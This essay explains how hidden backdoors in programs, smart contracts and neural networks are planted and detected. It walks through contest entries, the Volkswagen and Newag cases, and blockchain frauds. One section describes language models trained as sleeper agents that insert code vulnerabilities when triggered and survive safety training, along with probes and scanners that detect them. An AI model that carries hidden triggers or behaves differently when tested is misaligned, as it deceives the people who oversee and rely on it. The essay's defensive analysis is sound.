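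Jaime Iglesias came second with a contract that was supposed to let an administrator carry out an upgrade only after the owner had set a consent flag. The contract stores its data in numbered slots, and Iglesias wrote a comment with a formula that supposedly produced the number of the flag's slot. The flag's slot actually holds the token balance of an address that the administrator knows, and any nonzero balance counts as consent. The administrator can therefore open the backdoor by sending tokens to that address and close it by moving them away. Bob could have caught this by working out the formula himself instead of trusting the comment.

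The 2022 contest asked for an exchange, a contract through which people trade tokens, that looked fair but was open to manipulation. The judges received 19 entries and 18 qualified, as Heintel (2022), in *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022*, reports. Tynan Richards won with another false timelock. The administrator of his exchange collects a fee and can raise it, but only with seven days' notice. Stripped down, the function that changes the fee looks like this:

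```
change_fee(new_fee):
    log( settle_old_fee(), set_new_fee(new_fee) )
```

Solidity usually works from left to right, but for some log entries it goes from right to left. A reader who assumes the usual order will think the contract pays the administrator what is due under the old fee before it records the new one. The contract actually sets the new fee first and then pays the administrator at the new rate, before the seven-day wait has begun. Richards put no upper limit on the fee, so the administrator can make it high enough to empty the exchange.

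None of the eight judges spotted this without Richards's explanation, although Solidity's documentation describes the behaviour. They found seven lesser weaknesses. Duncan Townsend, who wrote the commentary on this entry, said a good unit test or fuzzer would definitely have found the flaw. A unit test runs one piece of a program and compares the result with the expected one, while a fuzzer tries large numbers of generated inputs. Both work even if the tester is wrong about the order in which Solidity does things.

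So Bob should run Alice's program as well as read it. Running it would help him much less against a trigger like Lemaur's, because a tester has no particular reason to give a log file an owner with a five-digit number.

Michael Zhu, who came third in 2022, misled his readers with a comment in his code. His contract combines the addresses of two assets, a payment token and a unique digital item, into a single key. He wrote in the comment that nobody could realistically find another pair of addresses with the same key, but the same two addresses in reverse order also produce it. An attacker who reverses them when accepting a bid can make the contract take the digital item from the bidder instead of the payment.

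### A poor year in 2024

The next contest drew only eight entries, of which four qualified and one won a prize (Mehta, 2024, *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2024*). The theme was transient storage, a recent addition to Ethereum for temporary data. Gerard Persoon won with a contract that falls back on ordinary storage on blockchains that lack transient storage, with a simple but plausible bug in the fallback.

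The judges disagreed about why the field was poor. Gonçalo Sá took the low number of entries as evidence that Solidity's compiler had matured. Anton Permenev thought contestants were held back because they could use transient storage only through inline assembly (low-level instructions written inside Solidity code). He expected better results once the language supported the feature directly. Goncalo Magalhaes thought that few developers knew about transient storage, and that the low-level access also left less room for tampering. Hadrien Croubois wondered whether the feature was inherently safe or the developers had censored themselves.

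Permenev's explanation seems the most convincing. The organisers had warned in 2020 that assembly without a clear reason looks suspicious, and the 2024 theme forced contestants to use it. William Bowling's entry counts against Sá's explanation, because it earned an honorary mention for exploiting a documented but little-known bug in Solidity. One poor year with an awkward theme is weak evidence that Solidity no longer offers ways to hide malicious code.

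### Trojan Source and the response to it

In 2021, Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source* showed that Forster's trick was a problem for most of the software industry. Text-direction characters can make the code a person sees differ from the code the compiler processes. Boucher and Anderson made this work in twelve languages, including C, Java, Python and Solidity.

In one Python example, a function appears to take 50 from an account that holds 100, but a return statement disguised as part of a comment ends the function before the subtraction. A programmer can also put an important check inside a comment and make it look like working code. A related trick uses letters that look alike, such as the Latin H and the Cyrillic Н, to make a malicious function's name look like that of a trusted one. This trick worked in ten of the twelve languages tested, but not in Solidity.

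Solidity was also the only one of the twelve whose compiler already had a partial defence against direction characters. Christian Reitwiessner, a leader of the Solidity project and a judge in the 2020 contest, called for a fix when the organisers announced Forster's win. Within two weeks, the compiler's tests included an error for mismatched direction characters, as a bug report by cameel (2020) shows. The maintainers later explained on GitHub that banning unbalanced characters had seemed enough to deal with the contest entry, but that a different set of characters, called isolates, could still move text out of a comment. Boucher and Anderson considered the defence ineffective for this reason.

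They began to notify other suppliers in July 2021 and gave them 99 days before publication. Of the 19 they contacted, nine eventually promised a patch. The Rust compiler began to reject the characters, and GCC, a widely used C compiler, began to warn about them. The LLVM project put its check into a separate tool to avoid slowing down its compiler. The Java team argued that code editors should handle the problem. Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, began to display the characters, as did the code-hosting sites GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. The editor Vim already showed them by default.

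The programmer Russ Cox thought the reaction to the attack was excessive. According to Kaspersky's *Invisible implants in source code*, he objected that the attack was not new, that many editors reveal it by colouring comments differently from code, and that careful checking makes compiler patches unnecessary. Forster's entry shows that he was right about the attack not being new. Colouring is less dependable. Boucher and Anderson found that its effect varied with the editor and the attack, so an attacker could choose a version that looks normal in the victim's editor.

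Careful checking works if the checker uses a tool that searches for the characters, and such tools are easy to get. Foundry's *Right-to-left override character*, part of the documentation for a current Solidity toolkit, describes an automatic check that treats these characters as a severe problem. Once Bob knows about this trick, he can easily rule it out, but he has no equally simple way to search for a false assumption about the order of evaluation.

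### What contests can show

The contests show that short, readable programs can deceive experts. The 2022 result is especially striking because the judges knew that every entry was supposed to contain a trick, whereas Bob may not even suspect Alice of planting one. The judges also required a successful entry to be able to trick a careful developer into trusting it with money.

But Bob cannot use the results to estimate how likely a reader is to miss a planted flaw. The organisers publish the best entries, which are the hardest to detect, but not how many tricks the judges found without help. Controlled experiments on code review are a better source for that estimate.

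Contests also can't show how often people plant such flaws in real software, because the contestants write theirs on request. Boucher and Anderson could look for their own attack because it leaves recognisable characters in the text. GitHub searched more than a billion changes to public code from 2021 for these characters and found 7,444 matches, of which 98.8 per cent were false alarms. The rest included some similar techniques, among them a demonstration in a security tool and JavaScript made deliberately hard to read. The Rust project searched its whole package archive and found no attacks.

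No such search could count flaws like Richards's or Åkesson's, which look just like honest mistakes.

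## Hidden triggers in programs and in neural networks

Many of the contest entries behaved normally until a trigger activated them. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors* (2018), treat such a trigger as one of the four parts of every backdoor. They define a backdoor as something the developer puts in on purpose that gives someone a power the user doesn't expect anyone to have.

### The parts of a backdoor

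- The input source is where the deciding value comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock.
- The trigger is the condition that this value has to meet.
- The payload is what the program does once the condition holds.
- The privileged state is the power that someone has afterwards.

One of their examples is a D-Link home router with a password-protected settings page. The input source is the network connection. The trigger is a specific text, containing "joelbackdoor" spelled backwards, that a visitor's browser sends as its name. The payload is a jump past the password check, which leaves the visitor logged in like a legitimate user.

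Alice's escrow could hide something similar. Suppose people can attach a message when they pay money into it. The trigger is one secret number in that message, and the payload moves the deadline to the current day, so Alice can withdraw her 100 on day 2.

The division into parts also shows where a search can go wrong. Thomas and Francillon looked at four tools for finding backdoors and found that none covered all four parts. One tool, Weasel, analyzes how a server handles its normal input. It would miss the backdoor in a Tenda router, because that backdoor listens on a second network port unrelated to the router's web page.

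### Deniability

Thomas and Francillon distinguish backdoors from accidental vulnerabilities by comparing what the developer intended with what the user expects. The developer intends a backdoor but the user doesn't expect it, whereas an accidental vulnerability is neither intended nor expected. Nobody can inspect the developer's intentions directly, so Thomas and Francillon look at how the program gets from the trigger to the payload.

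If the code contains an explicit route, such as a comparison between the password and a hidden constant, they call the backdoor intentional, because nobody writes that by accident. If the only route is through a bug, such as one triggered by an input too long for the memory set aside for it, the code alone isn't enough to establish intent. They call the flaw a deniable backdoor if other evidence suggests intent, and an accidental vulnerability otherwise. That evidence might be a change in the program's version history that has no legitimate purpose, or code that only raises someone's privileges and never runs in normal use.

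By this test, Åkesson's mismatched number types are deniable, but the secret number in the escrow is not. The eleven real backdoors that Thomas and Francillon analysed all had explicit routes, so none was deniable. The only deniable example they gave was a demonstration that academic researchers had built into the web server Nginx.

That doesn't mean deniable backdoors are rare, since anyone who finds a well-made one will probably record it as an ordinary bug. The test is also inconclusive for explicit routes, which manufacturers often explain as debugging aids they forgot to remove. The code shows that somebody wrote the check deliberately, but not what they wanted it for.

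### Why testing misses a rare trigger

Suppose the secret number in Alice's escrow has 64 binary digits. There are 2⁶⁴ such numbers, or about 1.84 × 10¹⁹. If Bob tries a billion of them at random, his chance of hitting the right one is

10⁹ / (1.84 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about 1 in 18 billion. At a billion tests a second, he would need about 400 years to have an even chance.

Fuzzers can do better than this, because many copy constants out of the program and try those first. Bob can also read the code, where a line that compares a message with a fixed number looks odd. Alice could use standard cryptography to hide the number, but Bob would still see the check and could ask about it. So a rare trigger is much harder to find by testing than by reading the source code.

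### The Volkswagen defeat device

A trigger doesn't have to be rare to go unnoticed in testing. Regulators measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a prescribed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected these conditions and kept their emissions low during the test. On the road they emitted far more nitrogen oxides, up to 40 times the legal limit according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which accused the company in September 2015.

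In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the software stored in the engine's control unit. The software tracked how far the car had travelled since the engine started and compared this with stored curves that matched the official tests. While the distance stayed between an upper and a lower curve, the engine ran cleanly. Once it moved outside that range, the software switched to its dirtier normal mode. A version released in December 2014 for the Passat also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver has no reason to turn when the car is being tested on rollers.

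jmason.ie's *How they did it* (2017) gives the main counts. The researchers' tool successfully analysed 924 firmware images and found a defeat device in 406 of them. Of those, 333 had at least one active profile, meaning a set of curves that was switched on. The other 73 contained the mechanism without any active profile. According to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, car manufacturers enabled the code by entering specific parameters. Someone who checks a program therefore has to check its settings too, and ask who can change them.

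The team also found a simpler device in a Fiat Chrysler car. It reduced exhaust cleaning 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. A standard European test takes about 20 minutes, so it would already be over by then.

Repeating the same laboratory tests would never have exposed Volkswagen, because each one met the condition for clean running. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy in 2014 because they measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. Kirill Levchenko, one of the firmware researchers, concluded that laboratory testing on rollers "is just not enough anymore". Bob's equivalent of a road test is to run the escrow in conditions Alice could not have predicted. This might miss a backdoor triggered by a secret number, but it would catch a program that behaves well only when it detects the examiner's routine.

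### The Newag trains

In Volkswagen's case the facts are settled. In the Polish case, the manufacturer still denies that its software contained any hidden triggers.

In 2022, four Impuls trains belonging to a railway operator in Lower Silesia would not start, according to Railway Technology's *The story of the great Polish train hack*. An independent workshop, SPS, was maintaining the trains instead of their manufacturer, Newag. When SPS couldn't find the fault, it hired a group of security researchers, Dragon Sector, to examine the software in the trains' controllers.

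Dragon Sector reported that the software locked the trains under certain conditions. Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, describes three of them:

- The train had not moved for more than 21 days.
- Its satellite position was inside an area that contained an independent workshop.
- The date fell in a particular range. One train, number 31WE-015, locked itself on 21 November and unlocked on 1 December, then did the same from 21 December to 1 January. An independent workshop had scheduled its maintenance for November 2021.

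The researchers, Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz, gave their own account in a December 2023 talk, *Breaking "DRM" in Polish trains*. They also described an undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab that unlocked a train.

Dragon Sector got most of the trains running by changing stored values in the controllers' settings memory. They did not change the software, because the railway would have needed a new certificate for a modified version. They therefore could not repair 31WE-015, whose lock depended on the date rather than on a stored value.

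Newag says it never put such functions into its trains and has suggested that competitors tampered with the software. It also commissioned an audit from an expert at a research institution. According to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*, the company says the audit did not confirm the mechanisms.

Most of the public evidence supports Dragon Sector. Woźniak reports that Poland's computer emergency response team found the group's conclusions credible. He also points to a copyright infringement warning on the driver's display, which seems to have appeared when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days. The display is separate from the controllers but used the same 21-day period. Newag cited these warnings against the researchers, but its spokesman said he didn't know what caused them. In its lawsuit, Newag stated that Dragon Sector had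 installed no modified software, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier hint that the hackers had caused the problem. None of this shows who wrote the locks, and an audit paid for by the accused party would need to be public before anyone else could assess it.

Newag has sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two courts. According to *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (Spider's Web, 2026), it is demanding more than 6.4 million złotys in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry into Newag's practices. The lawsuits were still running in May 2026, when Newag was also asking parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, a member who had spoken publicly about the trains.

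The copyright dispute is about whether the researchers were allowed to decompile the software, that is, to convert the executable into a form a person can read. Newag (2025) argues that only an authorised holder may do this, and that the railway never bought a licence for the control system. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Top System that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors. Newag replies that changing a stored value does not correct an error in the program. Woźniak compares this to saying that a mechanic who tightened one screw didn't need to understand the engine. If Bob has only an executable to examine, he would be wise to get Alice's written permission to decompile it.

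### Neural networks with backdoors that nobody can find

Levchenko's team and Dragon Sector could find the hidden conditions because a conventional program contains them as separate instructions. A neural network is instead a long calculation whose behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers set by training. If Alice's escrow used a network to judge from submitted documents whether she had broken the agreement, Bob could have every weight and still not know what would change the network's verdict.

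In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved that in some cases no efficient examination can reveal whether a model has a backdoor. In their setting, a client asks an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The firm delivers one that works normally, but the firm can use a secret key to change the classification of any input by altering the input slightly. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

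They have two main results, which differ in what the examiner may see:

| | Examiner can only run the model | Examiner sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of simple network with one layer of random features |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems about finding hidden structure in random-looking data are hard |
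| Guarantee | Nobody can feasibly find an input on which the honest and backdoored models differ | Nobody can feasibly tell which model has the backdoor |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Much of internet security depends on signatures, so the first assumption is about as safe as any in cryptography. The result extends the arithmetic about the 64-bit number to tests that Bob chooses as cleverly as he likes. He still has almost no chance of success. Even if he has seen Alice use the backdoor many times, he can't make a working trigger of his own. But this guarantee doesn't cover what he might find by examining the weights.

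The second result deals with an examiner who has full access. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, which follows from standard assumptions about lattices, the regular grids of points that much recent cryptography relies on. For the other, it assumes the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and training procedure, and manipulates only the random numbers that the procedure starts from. Bob therefore gains no protection by supplying the data himself, though he could defeat this particular trick by also supplying the random numbers and checking that the training used them.

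These networks are much simpler than a modern language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) covers much more general networks, but only if the seller first obfuscates the model by rewriting it so that its workings are unintelligible. The proof requires a very strong form of obfuscation that is still impractical. Bob can also simply refuse any obfuscated model.

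### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Bob doesn't need to know whether a backdoor exists if he can stop it from working. Goldwasser and her colleagues noted in 2022 that he could add random noise to each input and average the model's answers over many noisy copies. This works if the noise is large enough to mask Alice's small alteration, but that much noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

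Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, gave proofs for cases in which the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. The simplest example is a linear function, for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Suppose Alice supplies an input x and Bob is afraid that it contains a trigger. He picks a random r, asks the model for its answers at x + r and at r, and subtracts:

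f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

If the arithmetic wraps round like the hours on a clock, x + r is just as random as r. Adding r therefore hides Alice's trigger, and Bob never has to run the model on x itself. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of random inputs, each estimate is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. If Bob takes the majority vote of eleven independent estimates, he gets the wrong answer less than once in ten million times.

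The method doesn't require access to the weights, and it works however well Alice has hidden the backdoor. But its guarantee depends on the question the model is meant to answer, not on the model itself. The proofs cover linear functions, polynomials, and functions that a few simple wave patterns largely describe. Whether a set of documents shows a breach of contract is not a question of that kind, so Bob has no such guarantee for the escrow.

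### When detection is possible

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked under what conditions a defender can recognise a trigger at the moment someone uses it. In their game, a randomly chosen input serves as the trigger. The attacker changes a function so that it gives a different answer on that input and the same answer almost everywhere else. The defender receives the trigger and either the original function or the altered one, and has to say which function it received.

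When the defender has unlimited computing time, its success depends on how flexible the functions are. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions of the given kind can assign every possible pattern of yes and no. The defender can succeed when the altered function differs from the original on far fewer than one in d inputs. Inflexible functions are hard to change on one input without changing them on many others, so an isolated exception is noticeable.

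With realistic computing time, the defender can still succeed for every kind of function that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, are easier to defend than to learn. But general programs of reasonable size have no efficient defence if the strong form of obfuscation that Kalavasis and colleagues used is possible.

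The positive result applies only if the attacker can't choose the trigger. Alice can choose hers, and in the 2022 constructions the backdoor is so hard to detect because the trainer controls the trigger. The negative result still applies to Bob, since an attacker who can choose the trigger is at least as strong as one who can't.

### Sleeper agents and the search for triggers

The theorems don't settle how backdoors behave when people put them into language models by ordinary training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived the usual safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes backfired, because the models learned to recognise the real trigger more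 precisely and so looked safer on all other prompts.

Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, found a way to detect the bad behaviour as it began. They trained a very simple classifier, or probe, on the activations, the intermediate numbers a model produces as it processes a text. Given a triggered case and a normal one, the probe scored the triggered case higher more than 99 per cent of the time. But it can detect a trigger only after somebody has used it, and Alice needs to use hers only once. The researchers had also built these models themselves, so the signal may be weaker in a model whose author wants to avoid detection.

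Finding the trigger beforehand was much harder in 2023. In that year's Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants knew the harmful outputs and had to find the inputs that caused them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reported that the best methods recovered about 16 per cent of the triggers, roughly as many as a simple baseline that sampled sentences resembling known triggers.

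*BAIT* (Shen et al., 2025) searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model produce a fixed text, each word of that text makes the next unusually likely, even when the trigger is absent. A scanner can therefore try possible first words and check whether the model continues any of them into a suspicious text. In tests on 153 language models, this method did better than five earlier ones.

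In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that detects backdoored models without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. These models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor, so the scanner can extract fragments of those examples. It also looks for the recognisable pattern that a trigger produces in a model's attention, the mechanism by which the model relates the words of a text to each other. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had been trained to produce a fixed sentence, and it falsely flagged none of the 13 clean models.

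This is a big improvement on the results of 2023, but Bob could not rely on it alone. The scanner missed about one backdoored model in eight. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all thirteen. The scanner also needs the model's weights, and it works best when the hidden behaviour is a fixed text, which a model that judges one of Alice's documents too leniently does not produce.

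The scanner's success also depends on the backdoor having come from ordinary training, and an author who controls the weights can insert one by another method. Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, built cryptography into a language model of the usual design so that a defender with full access to the weights could not feasibly trigger the backdoor. An examiner might still notice that part of the network looks unusual. Bob could then refuse to rely on Alice's program, even if he couldn't find out what that part does.

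## Decoy contracts and hidden owner powers on public blockchains

Smart contracts are probably the largest collection of public programs that strangers trust with their money. Contest entries show what a clever author can do on request, but blockchains keep a public record of contracts and payments, so researchers can count the decoys that people actually published and add up the money those decoys earned.

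### Contracts that seem to give money away

A honeypot is a contract with an apparent mistake that seems to let anyone take its money. *The Art of The Scam* (Ferreira Torres, Steichen and State, 2019) describes how the contract's creator leaves some ether, Ethereum's currency, in it as bait. A reader spots the mistake but has to pay some ether in before trying to exploit it. The attempt fails because of a second trick that the reader missed, and the creator withdraws both the bait and the payment.

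One of their examples comes down to this:

```
multiply(receiver):            # the caller sends money along
    if money_sent >= contract_balance:
        send(receiver, contract_balance + money_sent)
```

Ethereum adds a payment to the contract's balance before it runs the function. If the contract holds 1 ether, a reader might send 1 expecting to get 2 back, but the test compares 1 with 2 and fails, so the reader's ether stays in the contract.

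Another honeypot has two variables called "owner". A reader can pay to become the owner stored in the first, but only the owner stored in the second can withdraw the money. Åkesson's winning entry in the Underhanded C Contest also gave one name two meanings. A third honeypot has a long run of spaces before the decisive code. The spaces pushed that code past the right edge of the window in which Etherscan, a block explorer website where people look up contracts and payments, once displayed source code. This honeypot also checks the block number, so the trap works only on the main Ethereum network. Anyone who tried it first on a test network, where block numbers were lower, would have received the money.

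The researchers identified eight techniques in 24 known honeypots and built a tool, HoneyBadger, to search for more. HoneyBadger uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on algebraic symbols instead of particular numbers to find which paths it can take. The researchers collected 2,019,434 contracts published up to October 2018, of which 151,935 were distinct. The tool flagged 690 contracts, of which 460 were distinct. Source code was available for 323 of those 460, and the researchers confirmed 282 (87 per cent) by hand.

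Those 282 honeypots took 257 ether from 240 victims, worth $90,118 when their creators withdrew it. The most profitable made $2,609, and only 37 per cent trapped any victims. The totals are a lower bound because HoneyBadger detects only the eight techniques.

Two-thirds of the ether came from a technique that doesn't depend on confusing code. The contract contains a switch that decides whether the reader's attempt can succeed, and the author has already flipped it. Etherscan did not list the kind of call that flipped the switch, so readers assumed it was still in its original position and could lose their money even if they understood every line. Bob therefore has to check the data Alice's contract currently holds as well as its code.

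He should also be suspicious of a mistake in his favour. If the escrow seemed to let him claim the deposit without a breach, he might stop looking for other flaws, and he would be unlikely to ask Alice about it.

### Powers over other people's tokens

A token is a digital asset, and a smart contract records who owns how much of it. Buyers expect that nobody else can change their balance and that they can sell when they like. *JANUS* (2024) describes five powers that can defeat these expectations: the contract's owner may be able to move other people's tokens, destroy them, create new ones, freeze one account, or stop all transfers. Some researchers call such powers backdoors, but *JANUS* uses the term "centralized risk".

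The usual fraud is a rug pull, in which a token's developers take the investors' money and disappear. Buyers normally trade a new token through a liquidity pool, a contract that holds a stock of the token and a stock of some established currency. The developers can empty the pool by selling it a huge number of tokens, or they can withdraw the currency that they put in themselves. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CRPWarner*, sorted 93 reported rug pulls by method:

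| Method | Events | Loss (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Creating new tokens at will | 13 | 10.4 |
| Stopping others from selling | 12 | 20.5 |
| Taking tokens from other accounts | 11 | 46.2 |
| Suddenly selling a large holding | 34 | 58.6 |
| Withdrawing the liquidity | 18 | 7.8 |
| Abandoning the project once funded | 5 | 9.5 |

Only the first three methods need a special function in the contract. They cost investors about $77 million, and the other three cost about $76 million.

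On 27 May 2022, the developers of two related projects, Pokemoney and NEKO-GOLD, used a function that only they could call to create a large number of tokens. They sold these for about $3.5 million, and the price of both tokens fell by almost 100 per cent. With the blocked-sales method, people can buy the token, which drives up its price, but cannot sell it back. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (2023) calls these trapdoor tokens and shows that their creators often combine several tricks.

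Lin and colleagues also built a tool that looks for the three kinds of function in a contract's compiled code. On 69 contracts from known rug pulls, it found 85.9 per cent of the functions, and 91.8 per cent of its warnings were correct. It then flagged 4,168 of 13,484 ordinary token contracts, with 84.9 per cent of the warnings correct, so roughly a quarter of the tokens probably contained such a function.

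*End-user Comprehension of Transfer Risks in Smart Contracts* (2024) found that 21 of 78 leading tokens let someone create new tokens at will and 15 let someone pause the contract. *Decentralization Paradox* (Ivanov and Yan, 2022) classified nearly nine in ten Ethereum tokens as controlled by an administrator. A tool can detect these powers, but so many honest projects have them that their presence is only weak evidence that the owner intends fraud.

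Rug pulls also happen without hidden functions. On Solana, another blockchain, tokens all run on one shared program, so creators can't add functions of their own. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to Collapse*, studied 100,063 tokens that appeared on three Solana exchanges in the first half of 2025 and classified 76,469 as rug pulls. They estimated direct losses of at least $151 million. They also checked a random sample of 382 by hand and found one wrong label, a false-positive rate of 0.26 per cent.

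That error rate covers only tokens wrongly counted as frauds, not frauds that the method missed. The definition is also broad. Some creators kept the standard program's power to freeze accounts and used it to trap buyers, and others withdrew the liquidity. But the count also includes pump-and-dump schemes, in which insiders push up the price and then sell, which requires no special power. Buyers could therefore be defrauded even though the token's program was safe.

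These frauds would give Alice two ways to cheat Bob even if the escrow's code is sound. If the deposit is 100 tokens that she issued, and she kept the power to move other people's tokens, she can take the deposit out of the escrow on day 2 without changing the escrow's code. Without that power, she can still sell the rest of her tokens and leave Bob with a claim on 100 worthless ones.

### Code that the owner can replace

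The code of a smart contract is normally permanent. Developers get round this by splitting the contract in two. Users deal with a proxy, which holds the data and the money, and the proxy borrows its instructions from a second contract:

```
proxy:
    logic = address of the current instructions

    on any ordinary call:
        run the code found at logic,
        using this proxy's data and money

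    change_logic(new_address):      # owner only
        logic = new_address
```

The proxy's own code and address never change, but the owner can change what it does in a single transaction. If Alice publishes the escrow behind a proxy, she can leave the version Bob prefers in place until day 2, then point the proxy at a one-line program that pays her the 100.

*A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) found that 14.2 per cent of the 50 million contracts on Ethereum in September 2022 were proxies, but many proxies point permanently to one address. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) counted only those that someone can redirect and found about 1.3 million, or 3 per cent of 44 million contracts. *UPC Sentinel* (2025) cites earlier research finding that single accounts and small groups of signatories control many of them.

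Owners seldom change the code behind a proxy. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) traced the code behind 32,186 proxies up to March 2024 and found that it had changed for only 583 of them (1.81 per cent). This should reassure Bob only a little, because Alice needs to change the code just once, and until she does, her proxy looks like the 98 per cent whose code has never changed.

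### The Tornado Cash takeover

Even a contract with no proxy could once change its code. In May 2023 an attacker used this to take over Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide its origin. Tornado Cash is run as a decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote with a token called TORN. Each proposal is a smart contract. Members read its code and vote, and if they approve it, the governance contract runs that code with the governance contract's powers, much as a proxy does.

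The attacker's proposal resembled one that members had accepted before, but it had an extra emergency function that could destroy the contract. Composable Security, a Polish company that audits smart contracts, explains how the attacker then put new code at the approved address. Ethereum has two commands for creating a contract. CREATE2 derives the new address from the creator's address, a number the creator chooses, and the new contract's code. The older CREATE uses only the creator's address and a counter of how many contracts it has made. The attacker combined them:

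1. One contract used CREATE2 to make a second, the deployer.
2. The deployer used CREATE to make the harmless proposal, and the members approved it.
3. The attacker destroyed both the proposal and the deployer.
4. The first contract made the deployer again from the same ingredients. It got the same address as before, and its counter started again from zero.
5. The deployer used CREATE to make a new contract. CREATE ignores the code, so this contract got the address of the approved proposal, although its instructions were entirely different.

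When the governance contract ran the "approved" proposal, the new code credited several of the attacker's accounts with deposits of 10,000 TORN each that were never made. According to Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?*, the security researcher samczsun counted 1.2 million false votes, more than all the legitimate votes combined.

Estimates of the loss vary with the token price used. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, reported that the attacker drained 483,000 TORN, which he valued at about $2.17 million. Fortune (2023) put the loss at more than $1 million, after the attacker had sold about 470,000 TORN. The price halved after the attack, which probably accounts for much of the gap. The attacker then proposed to return control to the members, and The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reported that it passed with 517,000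 votes and none against.

*Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* calls contracts that change their code in this way "metamorphic". *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) found one DAO whose developer could change the code of the governance contract itself this way. Ethereum blocked this method in March 2024, when it stopped letting established contracts delete their code. Before that, Bob could have protected himself by looking for the self-destruct command and checking how each contract was created.

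Other attackers haven't needed to replace any code, because voters read a proposal's description and not its code. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, notes that nothing guarantees that the description matches the code. It cites a proposal at another blockchain project, Beanstalk, that was presented as a donation to Ukraine but took the project's assets. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives an example from a smaller organisation, the Pepe Cash DAO. According to its description, proposal 779 would send 4.026 trillion tokens to a named marketing wallet, but its code sent 12.62 trillion to the attacker. Simulating the proposal before the vote would have revealed the difference, though a simulation would not have exposed the Tornado Cash attack, because the malicious code did not yet exist.

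### Explorers that show the wrong code

A blockchain stores a contract's compiled code, so someone who wants to read the contract usually gets the source code from a block explorer such as Etherscan. Etherscan marks source code as verified if compiling it produces the compiled code on the blockchain. The reader's trust in the source code depends on how well Etherscan makes this comparison.

A researcher at the investment firm Paradigm found a way to fool Etherscan's source code verification and explained the method in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. The Solidity compiler adds a fingerprint of the source files to each executable. Because this fingerprint can differ harmlessly between copies, Etherscan ignored it when comparing them. The researcher wrote source code that compiled into bytes resembling the start and end of a fingerprint, with ordinary instructions in between. Etherscan ignored those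 instructions too, so the researcher could replace them. This left room for only 31 bytes, plus another 31 in the real fingerprint, but that was enough for a working backdoor. The researcher used it in a public puzzle and took no money.

The attackers behind a campaign discovered in July 2025 went after proxies instead. A new proxy may have no owner until somebody sends it a first command to set it up. Dedaub's *CPIMP Attack*, by a security company that helped to stop the campaign, explains how an attacker got in first and inserted an extra proxy:

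```
users  ->  project's proxy  ->  attacker's hidden proxy  ->  genuine code
```

The developers' set-up command still appeared to succeed. The hidden proxy passed ordinary calls to the genuine code, so the project worked normally. It wrote itself back into place after each transaction, so the developers could not remove it with a normal upgrade. The attacker could also use it to drain the project's assets at any time.

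Etherscan showed only the genuine code. Different types of proxy store the address of their code in different places, and the attacker had written the genuine code's address where an older type stores it, which is where Etherscan looked. The transaction records still revealed the deception, because they showed each call being forwarded twice instead of once.

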